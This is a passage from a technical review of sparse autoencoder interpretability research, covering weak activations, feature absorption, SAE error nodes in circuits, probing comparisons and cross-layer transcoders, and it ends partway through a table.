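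Strong bands can also look important for reasons mostly unrelated to their content. Delisle and Tan deleted latents one at a time and averaged the effect over the 50 top-ranked ones. They then repeated the ranking without latents aligned with the first principal component, which mostly reflects massive activations. Excluding these latents, which made up less than 4% of each dictionary, reduced the average effect from 0.097 to 0.013 nats in GPT-2 and from 0.040 to 0.005 in Pythia-6.9B, but only from 0.018 to 0.015 in Gemma 2 9B. A graded ablation that includes these latents could exaggerate the contrast between strong and weak features severalfold.

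Two other studies grade latents by strength or rank but do not test whether the model uses them. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the strongest latent on each input explained 25% of the variance, the strongest ten explained 84% and the strongest twenty explained 95%. Hundreds of others accounted for nearly all of the remaining 5%, but a small share of the variance can matter a lot, as the massive activations show. *FailSAE* (2026) trained a separate classifier on SAE latents to predict when a vision-language model would answer wrongly. The classifier's accuracy on three datasets rose as the number of latents increased from 50 to 300, but using all 49,152 lowered it by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. The extra latents may have made the classifier overfit. The model has no such classifier, so this result is only weak evidence of which latents the model uses.

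### Weak activations are harder to label

Researchers often discount weak activations because they do not fit a latent's label. Bricken and colleagues documented this mismatch in 2023 with a latent for Arabic script. 98% of the tokens were Arabic when the latent's activation was above 5, but only 25% were when it was barely active. A human annotator also scored samples from 11 equal intervals of each latent's activation range and found the higher intervals more consistent with the proposed label.

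Only 0.13% of the training tokens were Arabic, so a quarter is almost 200 times the usual rate, even for the faintest activations. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent at a slight angle to the true feature could behave inconsistently at low strengths. The matching latent from a second model, trained from a different starting point, was more specific in the weakest range, so at least some of the impurity comes from the particular model or SAE and not from the concept.

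Later work found the same pattern. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a latent that fired inside Python docstrings over the top 70% of its activation range but in many unrelated contexts below that. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) examines a model that sorts news articles into four topics. One latent activated most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general. Another responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle and more weakly to space probes, the USS Enterprise and the verb "shuttled".

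Kerrigan and colleagues call low activations "noisier and less important", but they cite earlier papers for this and did not measure importance themselves. Their own examples are some evidence against it. All six of the weaker conflict examples they show were "World" articles, and the model classified all six correctly. For a model that has to recognise world news, a signal for conflict in general could be as useful as one for nuclear weapons. But the examples show only a correlation, because Kerrigan and colleagues did not remove the activation to see whether the prediction changed.

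Bricken and colleagues ran such a test on the Arabic latent by setting it to zero throughout a text and measuring how the model's predictions changed. The latent helped predict Arabic tokens in texts where it was strongly active and, to a lesser extent, in texts where it was about half as strong. Half strength is well above the barely active range, so the test does not cover the activations that are hardest to label. In their one-layer model, stronger activations should have larger effects because each latent contributes almost linearly to the output scores. They note that for deeper models this relies on heuristic arguments.

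Their DNA latent shows how a useful activation can look like a mistake. It fires on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", before the DNA sequence begins. A labeller looking for strings of A, C, G and T would count this as a false positive, but turning the latent off made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed. The activation looked wrong because the label described the current token, when the model was using the latent to predict the next token.

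Quirke and colleagues tested more broadly whether latents that are hard to label matter less. They used a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. Theirs was binary, so every active latent had a strength of 1. They sorted the latents by how well a language model's explanation predicted where they fired, then divided them into bins with about the same total number of activations. Deleting any one bin raised the loss by nearly the same amount, except for two bins of highly interpretable latents, which raised it more.

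This is good evidence that a model can use latents that are hard to label. But it concerns whole latents rather than their weak activations, and it comes from one layer of a model with 135 million parameters. Decoder directions in a transcoder can also differ in length, so equal numbers of activations can change the layer's output by different amounts.

Making activations binary was meant to remove the messy low range, but it raised the loss and produced more latents that fired very often and had no clear meaning, including one that fired on over half of all tokens. Quirke and colleagues suspect that training had moved information from the weak activations into these latents. If so, the weak activations held information useful for reconstruction, though not necessarily for the model's own computation.

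Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that raising L0 made simple token patterns worse at explaining latents but improved the scores of probes for known properties. The probes used pre-activations, so the improvement must come from better directions and not from the extra activations kept at a higher L0.

### Many small readings at once

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives a mathematical reason why an SAE could discard something large in small pieces. In symbols, its model of a stable component plus a random remainder is

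h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is a stable cue, such as the word "wait" in a model's written reasoning, and g is everything that varies between different ways of writing the same reasoning. The varying part g has a typical length of 1 and is spread over m directions, all of them in the dictionary.

Each of the m directions gets a reading of about b/√m. With an L1 penalty, the best strengths come from soft thresholding at λ/2. If u is the threshold divided by the typical reading, the theorem states that

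share of the varying part's squared length that survives ≤ 0.80 × e^(−u²/2) / u

The typical reading falls as m grows, so u rises and the surviving share shrinks exponentially with m. The cue's reading remains a regardless of how many other directions there are, so the cue survives easily if a is well above the threshold.

If a component of typical length 1 is spread over 100 directions, its readings are around 0.1. With a threshold of 0.3, u is 3, and the formula gives a limit of 0.3%. Calculating the averages directly for the same random model gives the shares below, which allow for both positive and negative readings.

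| Directions | Typical reading | Kept by a hard threshold of 0.3 | Kept by a soft threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 95% | 35% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 52% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2.9% | 0.04% |

When the component is spread over 100 directions, about three tokens in four have no reading above the threshold. A single feature of strength 1 would have kept its full strength under the hard rule and 0.7 under the soft one. How much of a component the SAE keeps therefore depends on how many directions it is spread over, even when its length is the same. The dictionary is perfect, so all of this loss is activity below the threshold.

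It is less clear whether the model could use such a component. If the 100 readings always rose and fell together, they would form one fixed direction, and training could give that direction its own latent with a reading of 1. The SAE has to lose the component only when the combination of readings keeps changing, and then a later neuron with fixed weights cannot collect it either. Most of the contributions cancel, so a neuron with a weight vector of length 1 receives a typical input of only 0.1. For 50 weak latents to all push one neuron the same way, they must be active together, and an SAE could learn to represent that combination with a single latent.

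The model could still use the varying component by reading many of its directions with different neurons. Removing one weak activation would change little, while removing all 100 would change the layer's input by a vector of length 1. In that case, removing weak activations together should reveal much more than removing them one at a time, provided that later layers respond nonlinearly. None of the ablations above compares the joint effect with the sum of the individual effects.

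The paper's experiments test what SAEs keep, not what they discard. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers selected the 100 latents that best distinguished reasoning from other text. They could activate 45 to 90% of these latents by adding a few of the tokens most associated with each one to ordinary text. The other latents depended more on context, but none passed a further test with counterexamples written by a language model. These results fit the idea that SAEs keep the token cues that accompany reasoning and lose the rest, which varies more. But the results would look the same if the models represented nothing beyond the cues, or if the SAE dictionary contained the rest as features that this selection method missed.

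### Features whose latents stay silent

A latent can also be inactive while its feature is strongly present. Treating every inactive latent as a case of weak activity would overstate what the SAE discards, because other latents may encode the same information.

Bal looked for such cases in the toy network with 32 possible features in eight dimensions. For each of the 22 features that the network represented well, Bal found the latent with the closest decoder direction, presented the feature alone 500 times and recorded how often the latent fired. In a deliberately poor TopK SAE with 13 active latents, the matched latent never fired for 17 of the 22 features. In the summary, Bal describes these as 77% of the features that pass a standard recovery test, a cosine of at least 0.90, but the paper identifies only one of the 17 as passing. Most of the 17 were apparently poor matches.

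In a more carefully controlled rerun, 18 features passed the test, and three of their latents never fired. A fourth latent either passed without firing or failed the test, depending on the software build. Bal attributes this fourth case, and the silent latents in the first run, to competitive inertness, which means that a latent points in the right direction but other latents keep it out of the k largest.

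The active latents left little out. Across Bal's training runs, SAEs with 13 active latents had about 1/34 the squared error of SAEs with four, even though those with four recovered every feature's direction. Most of the silent latents' content must have gone into other latents, so deleting or restoring the silent ones would be a poor test of which activations matter to the network.

The three other silent latents in the rerun, and two in the better SAE with four active latents, were silent for a different reason. The toy network stored some features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and the SAE gave each pair one latent, which fired for one feature and had a strongly negative reading for the other. Lowering the threshold to any positive value would not recover the second feature, so that feature is better described as having no latent of its own. Bal also tried the test on a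 public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts. Only seven had a reasonably close matching latent, and one of those seven latents never fired.

Feature absorption is a better documented case. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examined an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B in which one latent fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", which the model could spell correctly. A separate latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" feature.

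Deleting the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction and repeated the deletion, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore using first-letter information, but that information was in the "short" latent rather than in a "starts with S" latent.

The sparsity penalty favors absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular features, each present at strength 1. Representing them with two separate latents takes a total strength of 2. One latent pointing halfway between them reproduces the same activation at a strength of √2 (about 1.41), which lowers the L1 penalty and reduces L0 from 2 to 1. In a toy model with four features, an SAE learned all four correctly when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one feature could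 occur only alongside another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

Absorption can occur without leaving any SAE error. In that case, adding the silent latent back at its raw reading would count the feature twice. Absorption may also explain why some of the "shovel" latents switched off when Bolik and colleagues added an adjective, if latents for the more specific description activated instead. To distinguish absorption from sub-threshold loss, a researcher has to check how much of the feature's direction the whole reconstruction contains, not just whether one latent is active.

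SAEs may also be missing features, and tests with planted features show how common this can be. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They trained four types of SAE with the correct number of latents and L0. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, and JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which selects the largest activations across a batch of tokens) and Matryoshka SAEs (which learn nested dictionaries) recovered only 7 to 9%.

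The paper describes the recovered features as the most highly activated, but the experiment varied only how often features occurred. Their frequencies ranged from about one activation in 300,000 to one in 16, while their strengths were all drawn from the same distribution centred on 1. The missed features had no matching latent, so the result concerns absent features rather than activity below a threshold. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types recovered almost none, so differences in frequency were not the only problem. Those three types still explained about 67% of the variance.

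Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language-model activations while keeping some of the SAEs' components random. A version whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points did about as well as a fully trained SAE on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on editing specific facts (0.73 compared with 0.72). Graded ablations would benefit from the same control. If deleting the weakest band of latents raises the loss as much per unit of squared length in a near-random SAE as in a trained one, the increase shows that the model depends on that part of the activation, but not that the trained SAE's weak latents are features the model uses.

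## Restoring the error in specific tasks

A narrow task can show what information the SAE error carried, which a rise in average loss does not, because researchers know what information the task requires. For example, to continue "The girls that the assistants hate" correctly, a model has to use the fact that the subject is plural and predict "go" rather than "goes". The experiments below act on the whole SAE error or on active latents, so none of them isolates sub-threshold activity.

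### The error as a node in a circuit

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding the latents a model uses for a task. The method writes each activation as reconstruction plus error, x = x̂ + ε, and puts both back into the running model. Each latent at each token becomes a component, or node, that researchers can alter separately, while the whole error at each token is one unlabelled node.

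*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* explains why these circuits need error nodes. The method inserts many SAEs at once, and without error nodes their errors accumulate until the model barely works. With error nodes, every SAE passes its input through unchanged, but information can then bypass the latents. This creates a bad incentive, because a worse SAE leaves more of the activation to the error node. If every SAE reconstructed nothing, the error nodes would carry the entire activation, and a circuit made only of those nodes would reproduce the model perfectly without showing how it works.

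Activation patching measures how much a node matters. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and copy the node's value from the second run into the first. Let m be the log probability of the second prompt's verb ("have") minus that of the first prompt's verb ("has"). The node's indirect effect is

IE = m(first prompt with the copied value) − m(first prompt)

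If copying the error changes m from −4 to −3, the effect is 1, and the ratio of the probability of "have" to that of "has" becomes 2.7 times as large.

Patching every node separately would take one run per node. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two forward runs and one backward run:

IE ≈ ∇m · (a₂ − a₁)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the node's values on the two prompts, and ∇m is the gradient of m with respect to the node on the first prompt. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change, so it fails when later layers don't respond to small changes. Suppose a node adds ReLU(a − 1) to m, and its value goes from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the estimate is 0 because the gradient at 0 is zero. Marks and colleagues therefore average the gradient over ten points between the two values. This method, called integrated gradients, gives 2.1 in the example.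 In their tests, plain attribution patching was accurate for most latents and errors but underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

An error node gets one score for everything it contains. If a weak feature in the error raises m by 0.5 and an unlearned feature lowers it by 0.5, the score is zero even though the model uses both. The score also misses anything that is the same on both prompts, even if the model's output depends heavily on it.

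### Faithfulness

The nodes whose average effect exceeds a chosen threshold form the circuit. To test it, Marks and colleagues replace every other node with its average value over the task's prompts and calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures the preference for the correct verb. m(C) is its value with only the circuit intact, m(M) its value in the full model, and m(∅) its value with every node set to its average. If these are 4, 5 and 1, the faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4. Marks and colleagues ignore the first third of each circuit, because the early layers mostly process specific words that differ between the prompts used to find the circuit and those used to test it.

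About 100 nodes explained most of the performance of Pythia-70M on agreement tasks, and about 500 explained most of Gemma 2 2B's. When the researchers removed all error nodes from the residual stream, performance dropped severely and stayed well below the full model's. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP layers did less damage. (MLP layers are the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention.)

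Removing the errors of residual-stream SAEs probably does more damage because these SAEs replace the whole stream at that point. An attention or MLP layer only adds to the stream, so a bad reconstruction of its output leaves the rest intact. The splicing results for Pythia-70M fit this explanation. Inserting one residual-stream SAE raised the loss by 0.24 to 0.58, compared with 0.06 to 0.15 for an MLP SAE and 0.01 to 0.05 for an attention SAE, although the residual-stream SAEs explained at least as much of the variance as the attention SAEs. The greater damage is therefore not evidence that residual-stream errors contain a special kind of information.

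The errors alone are not enough for the task. Deleting just a few of the circuit's latents from the otherwise intact model left it unable to choose the right verb, even with every SAE error still in place. In the paper's first version (2024), error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs, so at least some of the errors' importance comes from faults that better training can fix.

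### Subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B

Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) investigated these error nodes in *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, an AI Safety Camp project whose results they describe as preliminary. They used Gemma Scope SAEs and sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The girls that the assistants hate". They confirmed that deleting residual-stream errors did far more damage than deleting MLP or attention errors, and focused on the residual stream. They scored nodes by attribution patching, which agreed almost perfectly with full activation patching for the residual errors at the two most important tokens.

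They first found that average faithfulness was misleading. On many prompts, the model gave the two verbs nearly equal probabilities, so the denominator of the formula was close to zero. For example, if m(∅) is 0.3, m(M) is 0.5 and m(C) is 1.5, faithfulness is 6. They therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts with m(M) above 4, where the model gives the correct verb at least 55 times the probability of the wrong one.

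On these prompts, the average faithfulness of one circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the others, so the average describes few individual prompts. Kutsyk and colleagues do not apply this correction to the original paper's results, since they selected nodes by a different score. But this variation is a reason to distrust any single percentage for how much of a task a circuit, or its error nodes, can explain.

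### Deleting the errors and restoring later latents

The highest-scoring errors were at the last token before the missing verb, "hate" in the example. In the published circuit for Gemma, they formed a chain through the layers leading to a "plural subject" latent in layer 18. Kutsyk and colleagues suspected that the model builds this feature gradually over several layers and that SAEs represent it only once it is complete. The errors in earlier layers would then hold intermediate results. Researchers at Anthropic call this spreading of a feature across layers cross-layer superposition.

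If the errors matter only because the model computes the "plural subject" latent from them, resetting that latent to its original value should undo the damage from deleting the errors. To test this, the team replaced the residual errors at the last token with their averages in the first 24 of the model's 26 layers. They then reset selected latents to their values from an undisturbed run.

| Errors at the last token | Latents restored | Faithfulness |
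|---|---|---|
| Averaged | None | 0.13 |
| Averaged | Top 25 in layers 18–19 | about 0.75 to 0.9 |
| Set to zero | Top 100 in layers 16–19 | 1.0 |

Restoring the "plural subject" latent alone was not enough to recover performance, so the original hypothesis failed. Restoring a modest set of latents in layers 18 and 19 recovered most of the performance, while restoring only latents in layers 16 and 17 recovered little. Much of the errors' contribution apparently reaches the output through features that SAEs in later layers do represent.

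This experiment restores latents, not the error, so it is only indirect evidence of what the error contained. A latent that encodes the subject's number comes after the damage and before the output. Restoring it would help the model choose the right verb whatever had gone wrong earlier, even if the reconstructions had merely disrupted the model's computation. Kutsyk and colleagues also point out that there could be a second path through the errors besides the one they restored.

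They also deleted errors in runs of consecutive layers. Short runs before layer 10 left faithfulness between 0.8 and 1, about as high as after deleting comparable latents. Deleting errors from layers 11 to 18 lowered faithfulness the most, to 0.3. Deleting errors from eight layers at once did more damage than deleting latents from the same layers, even when the latents had a higher total score. Later parts of the model can compensate for a missing component, so the results from short runs probably understate how much the model uses the errors.

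In most of these experiments, the team replaced errors with their average over the task's prompts, which all have the same grammatical structure. The average keeps whatever the errors have in common, while setting them to zero removes it. In the runs of consecutive layers, zeroing the errors did considerably more damage than averaging them, whereas zeroing and averaging latents gave similar results. The errors therefore seem to have a lot in common across the task's prompts. This could be information about the sentence structure, or a constant offset that keeps the activation in its usual range.

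But once Kutsyk and colleagues had restored the later latents, setting the errors to zero gave higher faithfulness than setting them to their average. This surprised the researchers, who had expected zeros to produce more unusual activations.

### Missing information or unfamiliar inputs

There are two main explanations for why the model needs the errors. They may contain information that later layers use. Or, as a reader suggested under the AI Safety Camp post, restoring the error may only return activations to the kind the model was trained with. The model wasn't trained on SAE reconstructions, so its later layers may respond badly to them regardless of what information the reconstructions lack. The plateau experiments make this plausible, since a model's output can change abruptly when an activation leaves the region around real ones.

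If the errors do contain information, it might be something other than intermediate results, such as features that the SAEs never learned or traces of an older mechanism that the model still uses alongside its main one. Kutsyk and colleagues find the first explanation implausible, because about twelve SAEs in a row would have had to miss something as common as verb agreement.

Sub-threshold activity would avoid this difficulty. Suppose each layer adds 0.1 to the "plural subject" direction, and every SAE has a latent for that direction with a cut-off of 0.55. These latents stay inactive for the first five layers, while the feature grows from 0.1 to 0.5. All five SAEs therefore leave the feature in their errors, even though each has a latent for it. This example is hypothetical, but researchers could check for the effect by refitting the strengths of the inactive latents in the layers before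 18.

To find features spread across layers, the team also trained a crosscoder, an SAE variant that represents several layers with one shared list of latents. The attempt failed because many of the crosscoder's latents never became active.

The best evidence that the errors contain information the autoencoder missed comes from patching them between prompts. When the researchers gave a sentence the error from its counterpart with the opposite number, the model's answer moved towards the counterpart's verb. If errors only kept activations in their usual range, an error from a singular sentence would not push the model towards a singular verb. The reader who had proposed the unfamiliar-input explanation agreed that this result makes it much weaker, although both explanations could be partly true.

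The evidence is not conclusive, since a mismatched error could also make the model less certain. If the model strongly prefers "go", any loss of certainty will look like a shift towards "goes". However, uncertainty alone does not easily explain the result for the layer 24 error in the published circuit, because patching that error moved the model away from the counterpart's verb. A useful control would be to patch in the error from a sentence with a different subject of the same number. If this weakened the model's preference just as much, the mismatch would be responsible for the effect, rather than information about number.

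Even if the errors carry information about the subject's number, that information may come from shrinkage, where the autoencoder underestimates the activation of an active "plural" latent. Replacing that error with one from a singular sentence would push the model towards the singular verb, even though no feature was missing or below its cut-off.

The reader also suggested restoring the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. If only the nonlinear part restored performance, that would favour the unfamiliar-input explanation. If the linear part restored it, the errors might contain features that are too weak for an SAE to gain much by representing them. Engels and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, each part did damage in proportion to its size, but we can't tell from an average over all kinds of text which part carries the subject's number.

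Patching the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately would show which one affects the model's choice of verb, but it would not be enough to identify sub-threshold activity. That activity can fall into either part, and the linear part will usually differ between singular and plural sentences whenever the activation does. The test would also need to restore the refitted silent latents on their own.

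### Probes on activations, latents and reconstructions

Probing is another way to look for lost information. A researcher trains one classifier on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions, which lack the error. If the first classifier does better, the error contained information useful for the classification.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made this comparison with probes that detect harmful requests in layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some test prompts came from new datasets and included jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) not seen in training. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A linear probe on the original activations had an AUROC above 0.999 even on the new kinds of prompt.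 The table shows how much worse probes did on the reconstructions, presumably also in AUROC.

| SAE | Training prompts | Similar test prompts | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar kinds of prompt, the probe did almost as well with the reconstruction as with the original. On new kinds, switching from the original to the reconstruction raised the share of pairs the probe ranked wrongly from less than 0.1% to about 5%. Fine-tuning the SAE on chats removed only about a fifth of this gap, so a lack of chats in the SAE's training data was probably not the main cause. But the reconstructions may still have contained enough information to classify the new prompts, since a probe trained on them could have learned a rule that worked only for familiar ones.

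Probes on individual latents also did worse than the linear probe. Those that used five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse on new ones. The team had expected the opposite, because a few meaningful latents seemed less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, again mainly in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained probes on the 16 or 128 latents that best separated the two classes, and five standard kinds of classifier on the original activations. They used validation data to pick the best method for each task and test data to measure its accuracy. SAE probes were the best method on validation data for 14 tasks, but including them among the options slightly lowered average test performance.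 They also gave no overall advantage with little training data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

How often SAE probes beat the standard classifiers depended on which tokens each method used. SAE probes that used only the last token did better on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's highest activation over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues let the standard classifiers combine information from all tokens too.

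These comparisons are weak evidence about the SAE error, because a probe on 128 latents ignores every other active latent and so can miss information that the reconstruction contains. SAEs with a higher L0 did give better probes, while dictionary size hardly mattered. As in the earlier comparisons of L0, the improvement could come from better directions rather than from the extra weak activations.

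In one task, a latent that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Probes on the original activations generalized better to French. The latent's pre-activation might have been just below its cut-off in French, or the model might represent the French phrase with different features. The probe scores are compatible with both explanations.

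Using fewer features can also help. In a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, many labels were apparently wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, a single latent was right more often than a probe on the full activation, because the full probe had more freedom to fit the wrong labels.

Samuel Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, disputed what such experiments can show. He argued in a comment on the Google DeepMind post that even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing, might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that a large gap between the two still counts against SAEs, because either harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or the SAEs failed to find it.

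Marks's objection is a good one against the comparisons with individual latents, since a rule based on a few latents may be too simple for the task. It does not apply to the comparison with reconstructions, because a perfect SAE would reproduce the activation exactly, and a probe trained on its output would do as well as one trained on the original.

### Why decodable information need not be used

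Tim Hua, one of the AI Safety Camp researchers, trained probes on the error itself. With AdamW, a common training algorithm, these probes were often more accurate than probes on the original activations, even though the error is calculated from the activation and cannot contain more information about the text. The advantage probably came from how the probes were trained. When Hua switched to standard logistic regression, all the probes improved and those on the original activations did best. The error is only about half as long as the activation, and AdamW seems to be sensitive to length unless its settings are tuned.

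Even a reliable probe can recover information that the model doesn't use, because later neurons may not respond to the probe's direction w. If a neuron's direction v is perpendicular to w, changing the error along w has no direct effect on that neuron.

Some of Hua's probes tested for combinations that a model would rarely need. For statements such as "Alice: The city of Krasnodar is not in South Africa", one probe detected whether either Alice was speaking or the statement was true, but not both. Such combinations were easier to decode from the error than from the reconstruction. Marks suggested that the directions for them mean nothing in particular, so nothing would lead an SAE to learn them. In that case, an SAE could discard them with little effect on the model.

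Hua also tested whether moving activations along directions that probes had learned for truth would change the model's answers. The prompts asked whether a statement about a city was true. The direction learned from the error was less effective at changing the answer. The comparison is weak because these probes were trained with AdamW, but it is an example of how accuracy at decoding a property can differ from influence over the output.

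For verb agreement, a researcher could combine the two methods by training a probe on the error to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, then removing only the probe's direction from the error. If the model still predicted the right verb, the information would be decodable but unnecessary for the task. If it started to predict the wrong verb, but not when random directions of the same size were removed, that would be good evidence that the model uses this information from the error. Repeating the test with only the refitted silent latents would show how much of the information comes from below their cut-offs.

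## Judging claims of complete decomposition

A researcher who claims that latents completely decompose a model's activations could mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that the latents explain most of the activations' variance. A stronger claim is that the model gives the same outputs when it runs only on activations reconstructed from the latents. The strongest is that the latents include everything the model uses.

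A researcher can support the claim about variance by measuring only the size of the discarded part, as long as a few huge directions do not dominate the total. With 64 active latents, Delisle and Tan's SAEs did better than 64 principal components but still missed 12 to 33% of the variance outside the first component. Supporting the claim about behaviour requires removing the discarded part from every layer the latents are meant to describe and showing that this preserves the outputs. A claim to list everything the model uses needs more evidence, because a model can use something without depending on it.

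*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model goes from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", but it also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". If the path through "Texas" were strong enough to produce the answer alone, a list of mechanisms that omitted the direct path would reproduce the answer and still be incomplete. The researchers found several such parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt.

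### Replacing a model's MLP layers

That example comes from an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model computed one output for one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer 3, for example, is

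ŷ₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the latents' strengths at the first three layers and each W is a decoder.

A transcoder also has sub-threshold activity, because its JumpReLU sets weak readings to zero. Its sparsity penalty is proportional to tanh(c·s), where c is a constant and s is a latent's strength times the length of its decoder vector. The penalty is nearly linear for small s, so it pushes weak activations towards zero as an L1 penalty does, but it levels off for large s and causes little shrinkage there. The error, y − ŷ, combines sub-threshold activity with absent features, wrong strengths and mistakes about what the MLP computes. The attribution graph results below all concern this whole error.

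The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, of which 88 were active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. A transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active on an average token, and its error was 21.7%.

Ameisen and colleagues then built a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs in the 18-layer model. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. But a transcoder that reconstructs almost 90% of the MLP outputs can still change the top prediction on half of the harder prompts. One reason is that errors accumulate, since each layer's latents are computed from activations that earlier errors have already changed.

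### An exact match on one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues record the error at every layer and token and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original model's output. Each constant appears in the graph as an error node, which has outgoing connections but no incoming ones.

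If y is the MLP's output and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction, adding the error node gives ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y for any ŷ, so the exact match is not evidence that the latents explain anything. Suppose an MLP computes x² and the transcoder predicts 2x + 1. At x = 3 the MLP gives 9 and the transcoder 7, so the error node is 2 and the sum is right. At x = 4 the transcoder gives 9, and adding the same error node gives 11, but the MLP gives 16. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which builds graphs from transcoders in the same way, states that the local model behaves like the original only on the given input.

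Ameisen and colleagues tested how far the agreement extends by making the same change to the activations of both models. One layer later, the effects on the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over further layers and were slightly worse for larger dictionaries. Frozen errors may contribute to them. If a layer's error contains a weak feature that the model uses, that feature will respond to the change in the original model but stay constant in the local one.

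The graphs were more accurate about single connections. The influence of one latent on another calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first latent in the original model. The graphs are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about particular mechanisms, but the correlation doesn't show that they contain all the mechanisms.

### How the scores count the error

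Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of error. To calculate them, they take the absolute value of every connection and rescale each node's incoming connections to sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of one node on another along paths of any length is the corresponding entry of

A + A² + A³ + …

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens without passing through error nodes. The completeness score is based only on each node's direct inputs. It is the average share of that input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output.

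The completeness and replacement scores can differ widely. Suppose the output depends on a chain of four latents, and that the output and each latent receive 10% of their input from an error node. The completeness score is 0.9. The replacement score is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, because a path from the prompt to the output has five steps, and error nodes supply 10% of the input at each one. The other 41% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, which are unexplained.

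For one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Since the completeness scores are so close, most of the difference in replacement scores probably comes from path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the matching path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores.

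Shorter paths are an improvement only if the model computes in those steps. Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph from the separate transcoders in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforce one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapses the "Copenhagen" latents into the first layer, so this interaction disappears from its graph. If the original model does have this interaction, the cross-layer transcoder's graph omits part of the mechanism despite its better score.

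Later transcoders have similar or better scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several activation rules on Qwen3-8B-Base, using the same 100 prompts for each. Its own rule pools the latents of all 36 layers and keeps the 360 strongest on each token. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, gives approximate results for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

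| Cross-layer transcoder | Active latents | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
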